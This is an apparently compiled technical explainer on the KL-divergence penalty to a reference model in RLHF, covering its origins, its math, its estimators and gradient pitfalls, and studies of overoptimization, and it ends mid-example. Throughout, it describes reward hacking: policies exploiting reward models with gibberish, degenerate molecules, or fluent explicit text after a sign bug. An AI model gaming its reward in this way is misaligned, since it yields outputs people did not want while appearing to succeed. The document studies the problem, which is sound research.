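# The KL-divergence penalty to a reference model in RLHF

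## What is the KL penalty, and where did it come from?

The KL penalty is an amount that developers subtract from a language model's reward during reinforcement learning. It grows as the model's outputs drift from those of a frozen earlier copy of the model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. By 2022 the penalty was a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that turned text predictors into assistants.

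RLHF usually starts with a pretrained model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. Developers fine-tune it on example responses written by people, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. People then compare alternative responses to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the SFT model so that its responses score higher. The model being trained is called the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives to response y for prompt x. A frozen copy of the SFT model, written ref(y|x), is the reference model. The reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons and only roughly approximates human judgment, so a policy optimized hard enough against it can learn to produce high-scoring responses that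 read badly. This problem is called reward hacking, or overoptimization.

For two distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is the average of the log-ratio of their probabilities, taken over samples from P:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. If P gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while Q gives each 0.5, then KL(P, Q) is 0.193 nats and KL(Q, P) is 0.223. RLHF puts the policy first and averages over the policy's own samples, which makes the penalty a reverse KL; a forward KL would average over the reference model's samples. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert describes the reverse form as punishing the policy for placing probability where the reference would not. The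 penalty is much smaller when the policy drops some outputs the reference would have written.

The full objective is the expected reward minus the priced divergence:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x), ref(·|x) )

Here r is the reward, and β, the KL coefficient, sets how much reward the penalty subtracts per nat. At β = 0.1, if the policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference does, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward.

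The KL penalty is easy to confuse with a different limit inside proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that most early RLHF work used. PPO generates a batch of responses and updates the policy on them. It stops rewarding changes to a token's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the probability under the policy that generated the batch leaves a narrow band, commonly 0.8 to 1.2. The band re-centers on the updated policy with each new batch, so many small updates can still move the policy arbitrarily far from where it began. The reference model stays fixed, so the KL penalty applies to the policy's total divergence from it.

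### Melodies, molecules and dialog

Control theorists were already studying "KL control", in which an agent maximizes reward while paying for deviation from some prior policy, before anyone applied it to text. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2016, brought the idea to neural networks that generate sequences. Earlier researchers had used pretraining mainly to give reinforcement learning a decent starting point, and the reinforcement learning then overwrote what the network had learned from data. Jaques and colleagues expected their hand-written rewards to be incomplete, so they wanted the data to keep its say. They trained a recurrent neural network (RNN) on real examples, froze a copy, which they called the Reward RNN, and trained a second network to maximize

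E[r]/c − KL(policy, Reward RNN)

Multiplying through by c gives the modern objective, with c in place of β. Subtracting the divergence is the same as adding the average log-probability of the output under the frozen network, which favors realistic sequences, and the entropy of the policy, which favors variety.

The main experiment was in music. A network trained on melodies from 30,000 songs generated too much repetition, with 63.3% of its notes belonging to excessively repeated runs. Jaques and colleagues wrote a reward from textbook rules of melodic composition (stay in key, resolve large leaps, don't repeat one note too often) and trained three variants of their method on it. Excessively repeated notes fell to 0.03% or less in all three. For comparison, they trained another network on the rules alone. Its notes had an average log-probability of −3.65 under the Reward RNN, or a probability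 of about 0.026 per note, roughly what choosing at random among the 38 available actions would give.

Listeners rated the melodies of all three variants above those of the original network. But the listening test left out the network trained on rules alone, so we don't know how much its drift would have bothered listeners. One of the two best-liked variants also used only the log-probability half of the penalty, with no entropy term. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for preserving what a network learned from data, but it gives little reason to prefer KL divergence to other ways of doing that.

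A second experiment, on drug-like molecules written as strings of letters, was less successful. The reward covered chemical validity, ease of synthesis and measures of drug-likeness. The model learned to earn reward by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule "N" or a long chain of carbons, "CCCCC…", which scored unrealistically well on one of the measures. Jaques and colleagues added penalties for any string that was shorter than all those in the training data or had a longer run of carbons. They do not report whether the KL term was already active when the model learned these exploits. Even with the added penalties, the model favored simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average on one drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Part of their explanation is that carbon was already highly probable under the frozen network. This is a general weakness of the KL penalty, because an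 exploit that is already likely under the reference model adds almost nothing to the divergence.

Two years later, a group with the same first author applied the objective to conversation in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun et al., 2019). The reward now came largely from people's reactions in chat, such as positive sentiment, longer conversations and typed laughter, with a smaller hand-written part for asking questions. The model also now learned offline, from a fixed set of 14,232 exchanges between people and earlier chatbots, without trying out new replies during training. Offline algorithms tend to overestimate the value of actions that the data barely covers, and they can't correct the error by trying those actions. Penalizing divergence from a pretrained dialog model kept the policy near replies for which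 there was some evidence.

Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, in sentences such as "where did you say to me?" With it, the chatbot spoke plausible English and became noticeably more polite and cheerful. The versions with the penalty averaged 14.0 to 14.7 on the sum of five seven-point ratings, against 10.6 to 11.9 for the three baselines. According to a footnote, the new chatbots drew better reactions from users than the pretrained model did before any reinforcement learning, but no better quality ratings. The penalty therefore helped quality mostly by keeping training from ruining the model. Jaques and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement over the pretrained model to rewards that missed much of what makes a conversation good.

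### Into RLHF

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, put the penalty into something close to modern RLHF. They took GPT-2, a pretrained language model from OpenAI with 774 million parameters, trained a reward model on human comparisons of its outputs, and ran PPO on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) )

The log-ratio averaged over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, so maximizing the average of R maximizes the objective J above. The tasks included continuing a passage of fiction in a positive or a vividly descriptive style, and summarizing news articles and Reddit posts.

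Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the extra term. As an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy's outputs varied. It also keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. The reward model was trained on GPT-2's samples, so there is little reason to trust its scores on text unlike anything GPT-2 would write. The third reason applied only to the style tasks, where the penalty was part of the task definition. Labelers judged style, and the researchers relied on the reference model to keep the continuation coherent and on topic.

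The paper's appendix contains samples from a run without the penalty, where the reward was a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The policy continued every opening passage with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive on average. Ziegler and colleagues then tried an entropy bonus alone and still got gibberish, though it was more varied. So the first of their three reasons for the penalty cannot by itself explain why it works. The other half of the divergence, the log-probability under a model of real language, kept the text readable.

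A bug in one training run showed that the KL penalty can keep text readable without making it good. The bug flipped the sign of the reward, but the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so while the researchers slept, the policy learned to respond to every prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text. Without the penalty, the same bug would probably have produced harmless nonsense.

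For the summarization tasks, Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts; for the style tasks, they adjusted it during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value. The next two OpenAI papers kept the formula but changed the reference model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with β = 0.05 in the main runs. Their reference was a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, so the penalty now kept the policy close to a competent summarizer rather than a model of general text. They repeated two of Ziegler's reasons for the penalty, which were to prevent collapse onto a single kind of output and to stay near what the reward model had seen. They did not repeat the "part of the task" reason, presumably because labelers now judged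 the whole summary.

InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, extended the recipe from summaries to instructions in general. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations from labelers, with 10% ordinary pretraining data mixed in, and used the resulting model as both the starting policy and the reference. They set β to 0.02 and gave the penalty only one purpose, to "mitigate overoptimization of the reward model". That is the lowest β in these three papers, but it doesn't by itself show that the penalty constrained the policy less, because β converts KL divergence into units of reward and each reward model has its own scale.

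Even with the KL penalty, early runs of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks, including reading-comprehension tests and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective, with a weight of 27.8, that rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to passages from the original pretraining text. This greatly reduced the declines on the benchmarks and barely changed how labelers rated the model. The KL penalty had allowed these declines because it averages over responses to the training prompts, which were mostly customer requests, and does not directly penalize changes in behavior elsewhere.

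### The policy that the penalty aims at

The objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, write it as one sum over responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The product in the denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to one. Call their total Z and divide by it:

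π⋆(y|x) = ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes β log Z − β KL(π, π⋆). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero, reaching zero only when π equals π⋆. So the optimal policy is π⋆, which is the reference model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose two possible answers are equally likely under the reference and have rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.72, the better answer has a weight of exp(1/0.72), about 4, and the other has a weight of 1, so the optimal policy gives the better answer a probability of about 0.80. Its expected reward is 0.80 and its KL penalty is 0.72 × 0.193, or 0.14, for a net of 0.66. Always giving the better answer would increase the reward to 1 but also increase the penalty to 0.72 × ln 2, for a net of 0.50, the same as the unchanged reference.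 At β = 0.1, the weights are about 22,000 to 1 and the better answer's probability is 0.99995.

By this formula, a response with zero probability under the reference keeps zero probability however high its reward. The formula also puts the optimum very far from the reference at the values of β used in practice. Reward differences in InstructGPT were log-odds of labeler preference, so a one-point lead meant that labelers would choose that response about 73% of the time. At β = 0.02, the same lead multiplies the response's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Real training runs stop well before reaching the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of π⋆ on their sentiment task and found that PPO, after the two million samples used in their main experiments, still fell significantly short of it at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. A policy may therefore stay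 near its reference as much because training stopped early as because of the penalty.

Lambert notes that the formula is also the starting point of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the same formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π⋆ is the posterior, the prior updated on that evidence. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, so π⋆ is exactly the reference model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. If two texts are equally likely under the reference model and are inoffensive with probability 0.9 and 0.3, their posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Training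 the policy then approximates that posterior with a neural network.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty belongs in the objective even when the reward is perfect. Without it, if one response scores highest, the best policy puts all its probability on that response, even if training explores the alternatives perfectly. On this view, collapse is a separate problem from reward hacking. Even for a task like translation, where the user may want only the single best output, they argue that a full distribution carries useful information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

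The argument is sound but limited, because how much variety the penalty preserves depends on β. As β shrinks, the posterior concentrates on the highest-scoring response, and in the two-answer example it has almost completely done so at β = 0.1. The Bayesian reading explains why a reference model should appear in the objective, but not how heavily to weight it, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on such settings.

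## How is the penalty computed, and how is its strength set?

The KL divergence in the objective is an average over every response the policy could write, and there are far too many to add up. For example, Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows more than 10¹¹² continuations of a single passage. Training code therefore estimates the divergence from the responses the policy has just generated.

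A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios:

log( π(y|x) / ref(y|x) ) = Σₜ log( π(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / ref(yₜ|x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

PPO implementations usually spread the penalty over the response by giving each token a reward of −β times its own log-ratio. The last token also receives the reward model's score, because the reward model scores only finished responses. Suppose a three-token response has log-ratios of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4 and a score of 1.5. At β = 0.1, the three rewards are −0.05, +0.02 and 1.46. They add up to 1.43, which equals the score minus β times the total log-ratio (1.5 − 0.1 × 0.7). The middle token receives a small bonus because it is less likely under the policy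 than under the reference.

### Fixed and adaptive β

With a fixed β, developers know the price of a nat but not how far the policy will move at that price. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For their style tasks they chose a target divergence instead and adjusted β during training:

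eₜ = (KLₜ − target) / target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ · (1 + 0.1 · eₜ)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in about 35 updates, which is less than 2% of a two-million-sample run at one update per batch. The actual targets were 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 for positive text, or averages of 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token.

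The controller makes runs comparable, but researchers still have to choose its target, with little more theoretical guidance than they have for choosing β. Later work mostly returned to a fixed β, starting with the OpenAI papers on summarization and on InstructGPT.

β sets how much reward is subtracted per nat of KL divergence, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by ten. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's samples.

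Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common alternative to PPO, makes the reward's scale vary from prompt to prompt. GRPO generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and, in its original form, divides by the group's standard deviation. It adds the KL penalty separately, without that rescaling (Liu, Liu et al., 2025, *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*). Suppose a group has eight responses, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The rescaled gap between right and wrong answers is 2.0 if four responses are correct and 3.0 if only one is. With the same β, the penalty is therefore about a third weaker, relative to the reward, on the harder prompt.

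### Three estimators

Most current code estimates the divergence with one of three formulas from Schulman's (2020) online note *Approximating KL Divergence*. Let w be the ratio ref(y)/π(y) for a sample y from the policy. The table applies the formulas to the earlier example, in which the policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the reference gives each 0.5, and the true divergence is 0.193 nats.

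| Estimator | Formula | First answer | Second answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log w | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k2 | ½ (log w)² | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 | w − 1 − log w | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

k1 is the log-ratio itself. It is unbiased, meaning that its average is the true divergence, but single readings vary widely and are often negative. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average is slightly off. k3 starts from k1 and adds w − 1. That addition averages zero, because the average of w over the policy's samples is the reference's total probability, which is 1. It tends to be positive when k1 is negative, so it cancels much of the noise, and the sum can't go below zero.

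Schulman compared the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. At 0.5 nats, k3's advantage over k1 nearly disappeared (1.7 times the true value against 2), and k2's average was 25% too high. He concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator". *DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, adopted k3, whereas InstructGPT had used k1, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026).

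k3 does badly when the policy has nearly abandoned something that the reference still favors. Change the policy in the example to 0.999 and 0.001, and the true divergence is 0.69 nats. In 999 samples out of 1,000, k3 reads 0.19; in the other it reads 493. Its standard deviation is about 15.6, against 0.22 for k1. The problem is worse when code applies k3 to a whole response instead of adding it up over tokens, because w is then the exponential of a much larger number. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) switched to k2 for this reason. It concerns models that refine a whole sequence rather than write it token by token, so its penalty has to work on whole sequences.

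A better estimate is possible but takes more memory. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) still sample responses from the policy, but at each position they compute the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions instead of using only the sampled token. This technique, called Rao-Blackwellization, gives an unbiased estimate whose variance is provably never higher than that of k1. In the two-answer example, which involves only one choice, the estimate would be 0.193 every time.

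Amini and colleagues say the method adds no computational overhead, since both models already produce the distributions it uses. But Liu and colleagues consider calculations over the full vocabulary infeasible for large models because of GPU memory. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a 1,000-token response requires handling about 50 million probabilities per model instead of 1,000, so memory is a reasonable concern for long responses and large batches.

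### Why a good estimate can give a wrong gradient

Schulman's note is about measuring a divergence. Training needs its gradient, which determines how to change the model's parameters to reduce the divergence. Changing the policy affects the average of an estimate k in two ways: it changes the value of k for each response, and it changes how often the policy generates that response. The full gradient has a term for each:

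∇KL = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇log π(y|x) ]

Putting KL in the loss means adding k to the training loss and differentiating through it. This gives only the first term of the gradient, because automatic differentiation doesn't pass through the sampling step. Putting KL in the reward means subtracting k from the reward as a fixed number, which gives only the second term. PPO usually uses k1 in the reward, and GRPO uses k3 in the loss.

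For k1, the first term is the average of ∇log π, which equals the gradient of the policy's total probability. That total is always 1, so the term is zero. Using k1 in the reward therefore gives the correct gradient, while using it in the loss gives only noise that doesn't depend on the reference model.

In the two-answer example, the true divergence rises at a rate of 1.39 nats per unit of probability as the policy shifts probability to its favored answer. The next table gives the average rate that each implementation uses when samples come from the current policy.

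| Implementation | Rate | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 1.39 | Correct pull toward the reference |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | No pull |
| k2 in the loss | 1.39 | Correct pull toward the reference |
| k3 in the loss | 1.88 | Stronger pull toward the reference |
| k3 in the reward | −0.49 | Push away from the reference |

The last row has the wrong sign. k3 is largest for the answer the policy underuses, so subtracting it from the reward discourages that answer even more.

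Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that k3 in the loss follows the gradient of the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference's samples. It therefore leads to a different optimal policy. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, the intended objective at β = 0.1 gives the worse answer a probability of 0.00005, while the forward version gives it about 0.05. At β = 0.72 the two nearly agree, at 0.20 and 0.24.

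Using k3 in the loss also changes how strongly each sample pushes the policy. If a token has become 100 times as likely as under the reference, the correct weight on its gradient is ln 100, or 4.6, while k3 in the loss gives 0.99. If the token has become 100 times less likely, the correct weight is −4.6, while k3 gives −99. k3 in the loss therefore only weakly resists increases in a token's probability, and occasionally produces a huge update to restore a probability that has fallen.

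Liu and colleagues recommend k2 in the loss as an alternative to k1 in the reward, and claim the first proof that the two gradients match. Tang and Munos had already derived the same gradient for k2. Both derivations treat the response as a single choice. Tang and Munos explain that this matters because an early token in a real response affects the divergence of everything after it. The correct gradient therefore weights each token by its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens. Computing k2 on the full sequence, which squares the log-ratio of the whole response, gives this weighting on average, but computing k2 at each token and adding up the results weights each token only by its own log-ratio.

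Suppose the policy and the reference are equally likely to begin a reply in French, but the policy has drifted far from the reference in French and not in English. The full gradient would correct the French and make French openings rarer, while the per-token version would only correct the French. So the claimed match holds for whole sequences, and per-token k2 gives only part of the gradient. Per-token k3 in the loss has the same gap. Its gradient matches that of the forward KL at each token, but the preceding text is sampled from the policy rather than the reference, so it doesn't match the gradient of the forward KL between whole responses.

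### Results in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 7,500 competition math problems, rewarding correct final answers. All samples came from the current policy, and β was 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β, as the wrong sign in the two-answer example would suggest. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1 and for Qwen at some values. The paper's text and a figure caption disagree about Qwen at 0.1. When its training was stable, Qwen performed about as well as it did with no penalty. In a smaller experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues also found k1 in the loss nearly indistinguishable from no penalty.

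k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both trained stably, and k1 in the reward scored higher. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative gain was 6.21% on two math tests and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. A relative gain of 6.21% would raise a score of 50% to about 53%. For Llama the pattern was the reverse, with 15.94% in math and 3.65% outside it, so the experiment gives no consistent reason to expect the larger benefit outside the training domain.

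These comparisons use the same β for each method, but the same β can produce different divergences. Lower values of β gave higher scores throughout, so k3 in the loss may have scored lower partly because it constrained the policy more at the same β. Tang and Munos compared the reward each method reached at a given divergence, and found little difference between k3 in the loss and a correct gradient when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same math problems. They suggest that the two directions of KL are nearly the same when the policy stays close to its reference.

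The methods did produce different results when Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. Training with k3 in the loss made little progress, the correct per-token gradient did better, and the full-sequence gradient did best.

Shah and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to isolating the effect of the gradient. They put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the gradient, and at β = 0.1 this beat k3 in the loss alone. The evidence favors k1 in the reward as a default. The many GRPO runs with k3 in the loss may still have had an effective penalty, since k3 in the loss does pull the policy toward the reference.

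### Settings and common errors

Training libraries offer several of these combinations, so training runs described as using "a KL penalty" can differ considerably. According to Shah and colleagues, verl users put k1 in the reward by turning on `use_kl_in_reward` and setting `kl_penalty` to `kl`, while OpenRLHF users set `kl_estimator` to `k1` and leave `use_kl_loss` off. Tang and Munos say that differentiating through the KL estimate might affect projects including TRL, another widely used library.

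For efficiency, developers often generate a large batch of responses and then update the policy several times, so the later updates use samples from an older policy. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. This correction also applies to a KL penalty in the reward, but a KL penalty in the loss needs its own correction, which Liu and colleagues report that implementations commonly omit.

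*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) adds the missing factor by multiplying k3 by π/π_old before differentiating. This matters even with fresh samples, where the factor equals 1, because its gradient supplies the term that KL in the loss leaves out. In the two-answer example, the rate becomes 1.88 − 0.49 = 1.39, which is correct. The correction still works token by token, so it omits the effect of early tokens on later divergence. DeepSeek-AI reports that uncorrected k3 gave huge weights to tokens that were very unlikely under the policy, which made training unstable.

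The average of k1 equals the KL divergence only if the samples come from the distribution whose probabilities the code uses. Many text generators change that distribution by sampling at a lower temperature, which favors likely tokens, or by discarding unlikely tokens. Suppose the policy gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The true divergence is 0.105 nats, but a sampler that always picks the likelier answer gives a k1 value of −0.288. Occasional negative values are ordinary noise, but persistently negative averages suggest a mismatch. k3 would hide the mismatch in this example because its value, 0.046, looks plausible.

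Ziegler and colleagues avoided the mismatch by building the lower temperature into the model before training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a similar remedy for tokens that the sampler discards. The training code records these tokens and excludes them from the policy's distribution too.

Code usually pads the shorter responses in a batch to a common length. The penalty's sum over tokens must exclude this padding but include the end-of-text token, because stopping is one of the policy's choices and part of the response's probability. Some models use the same token for both purposes, so code that masks every copy also removes the real ending. The policy can then change when it stops without being directly penalized for it.

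A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code reversed the KL penalty as well as the reward, and their model learned to write sexually explicit text. A reversed penalty alone would push the policy away from natural language. Presumably the code reversed the penalty first and then the combined signal, which restored the penalty's normal effect and left only the reward reversed. A normal KL value is therefore no evidence that the reward has the right sign. Human labelers rated the outputs throughout the run but could not stop it, and Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving any labeler the power to do so.

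## Does the penalty limit reward hacking?

The case for the penalty rests on two claims. The first is that a policy's true quality falls once it moves too far from the reference model. The second is that training with the penalty gives better quality at a given distance than training without it and stopping at the same distance. The first claim has strong support, but the evidence for the second is mixed. If the second is false, the penalty is only one of several ways to keep a policy from drifting too far.

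### Quality and distance

Stiennon and colleagues tested the first claim by training summarizers against a single reward model at a range of values of β, then asking labelers to compare the results with summaries written by Reddit users. In three runs against this reward model, β values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 led to divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats, so halving β increased the divergence fivefold. As the penalty weakened, the summaries first improved and then got worse. Eventually, labelers preferred the summaries less as their reward model scores rose.

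In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the policy furthest from its reference was 250 nats away, or more than 5 nats per token, since summaries were limited to 48 tokens. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to try gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended in a plea for help. It used nearly the same template for posts about a broken fridge and a dispute over a roommate's rent. A moderate distance did no such harm. One of the final models, with 1.3 billion parameters, ended 18 nats from its reference, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The best summaries in the β experiment scored about as high as the top 1% of human-written ones, and pushing the score higher made the summaries worse.

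Measuring such curves in detail with human labels is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work, whose score served as the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. This design detects a proxy's failure to learn the preferences in its labels, but not mistakes in the labels themselves.

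They compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, and its divergence from the reference is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to each curve, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at the peak, d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, and the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Under these formulas, the gold reward returns to its starting level at 4 times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

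Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimization before the gold reward fell. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's.

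These distances do not transfer between methods. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar reward, and Stiennon and colleagues had found the same with human judges. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting quality. However, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO-style training.

More comparisons also helped in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but they found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. In their model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that stays within K nats of its reference, and learns from M comparisons, can gain at most

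σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With K nats to spend, a policy can do roughly as well as choosing the best of eᴷ random responses. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the data cannot support a better choice than the best of those. Once K passes roughly log(pM), more divergence no longer raises the limit. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and doubling the data adds about 0.7 nats.

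To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward followed √log M closely (R² = 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M). Log M fit nearly as well (0.990), although the tests on the larger proxies favored √log M. These fits cover the peak's height, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice about the KL budget rests mainly on the theory.

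Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and "tilting", which reweights a pool of the reference model's responses to approximate the optimal policy of the KL-penalized objective. Neither method trains a policy, so the experiments do not show how a KL penalty behaves in PPO.

### The penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues tested the second claim by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy reward model of the same size under several KL coefficients. At any given distance from the reference model, the gold reward was the same whatever the coefficient. A larger coefficient only made the gold reward level off sooner, so they compared the effect to early stopping.

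The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence from the reference model, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. This is expected, because the objective's optimal policy has the highest proxy reward of any policy at the same divergence, and the gold reward does not appear in the objective.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's limit on each update also slows the policy's drift, and it seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though they could not explain why. Even if the penalty is equivalent to early stopping, it may be useful in practice, because developers don't have to time the stop as carefully when a run settles at a moderate distance from the reference model. They still have to choose β, and they can't see the gold reward in a real run.

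A more recent experiment favors the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, using a reward model trained on GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. They then measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred each policy's responses to a fixed set of reference answers.

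| Policy size | Before RL | RL without penalty | RL with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |

All the reinforcement learning runs used early stopping, based on the win rate on training prompts. The runs without a penalty therefore had early stopping as its supposed substitute, and still did worse. This doesn't clearly refute Gao and colleagues, because Ackermann and colleagues did not compare the policies at equal divergence. They also searched for the best penalty strength, while the runs without a penalty had no equivalent setting to tune. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they used an algorithm that made only one update per batch, so PPO's limit on updates had no effect. The explicit penalty may matter more when nothing else limits how fast the policy changes.

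The KL penalty is also a crude control because it penalizes every departure from the reference, whether or not the reward model can score it correctly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a sweep of β on a one-billion-parameter summarizer. Higher values kept the policy closer to its reference but limited exploration. A method that instead suppressed updates where the reward model seemed unreliable reached a higher peak gold reward at a moderate divergence.

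### Large rewards at a small divergence

Limiting the divergence does not always limit the harm. Suppose one output in a million has a proxy reward of a million and all others have a reward of zero, so the reference model's mean reward is 1. A policy that produces the exceptional output 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference, has a divergence of

0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.08 nats

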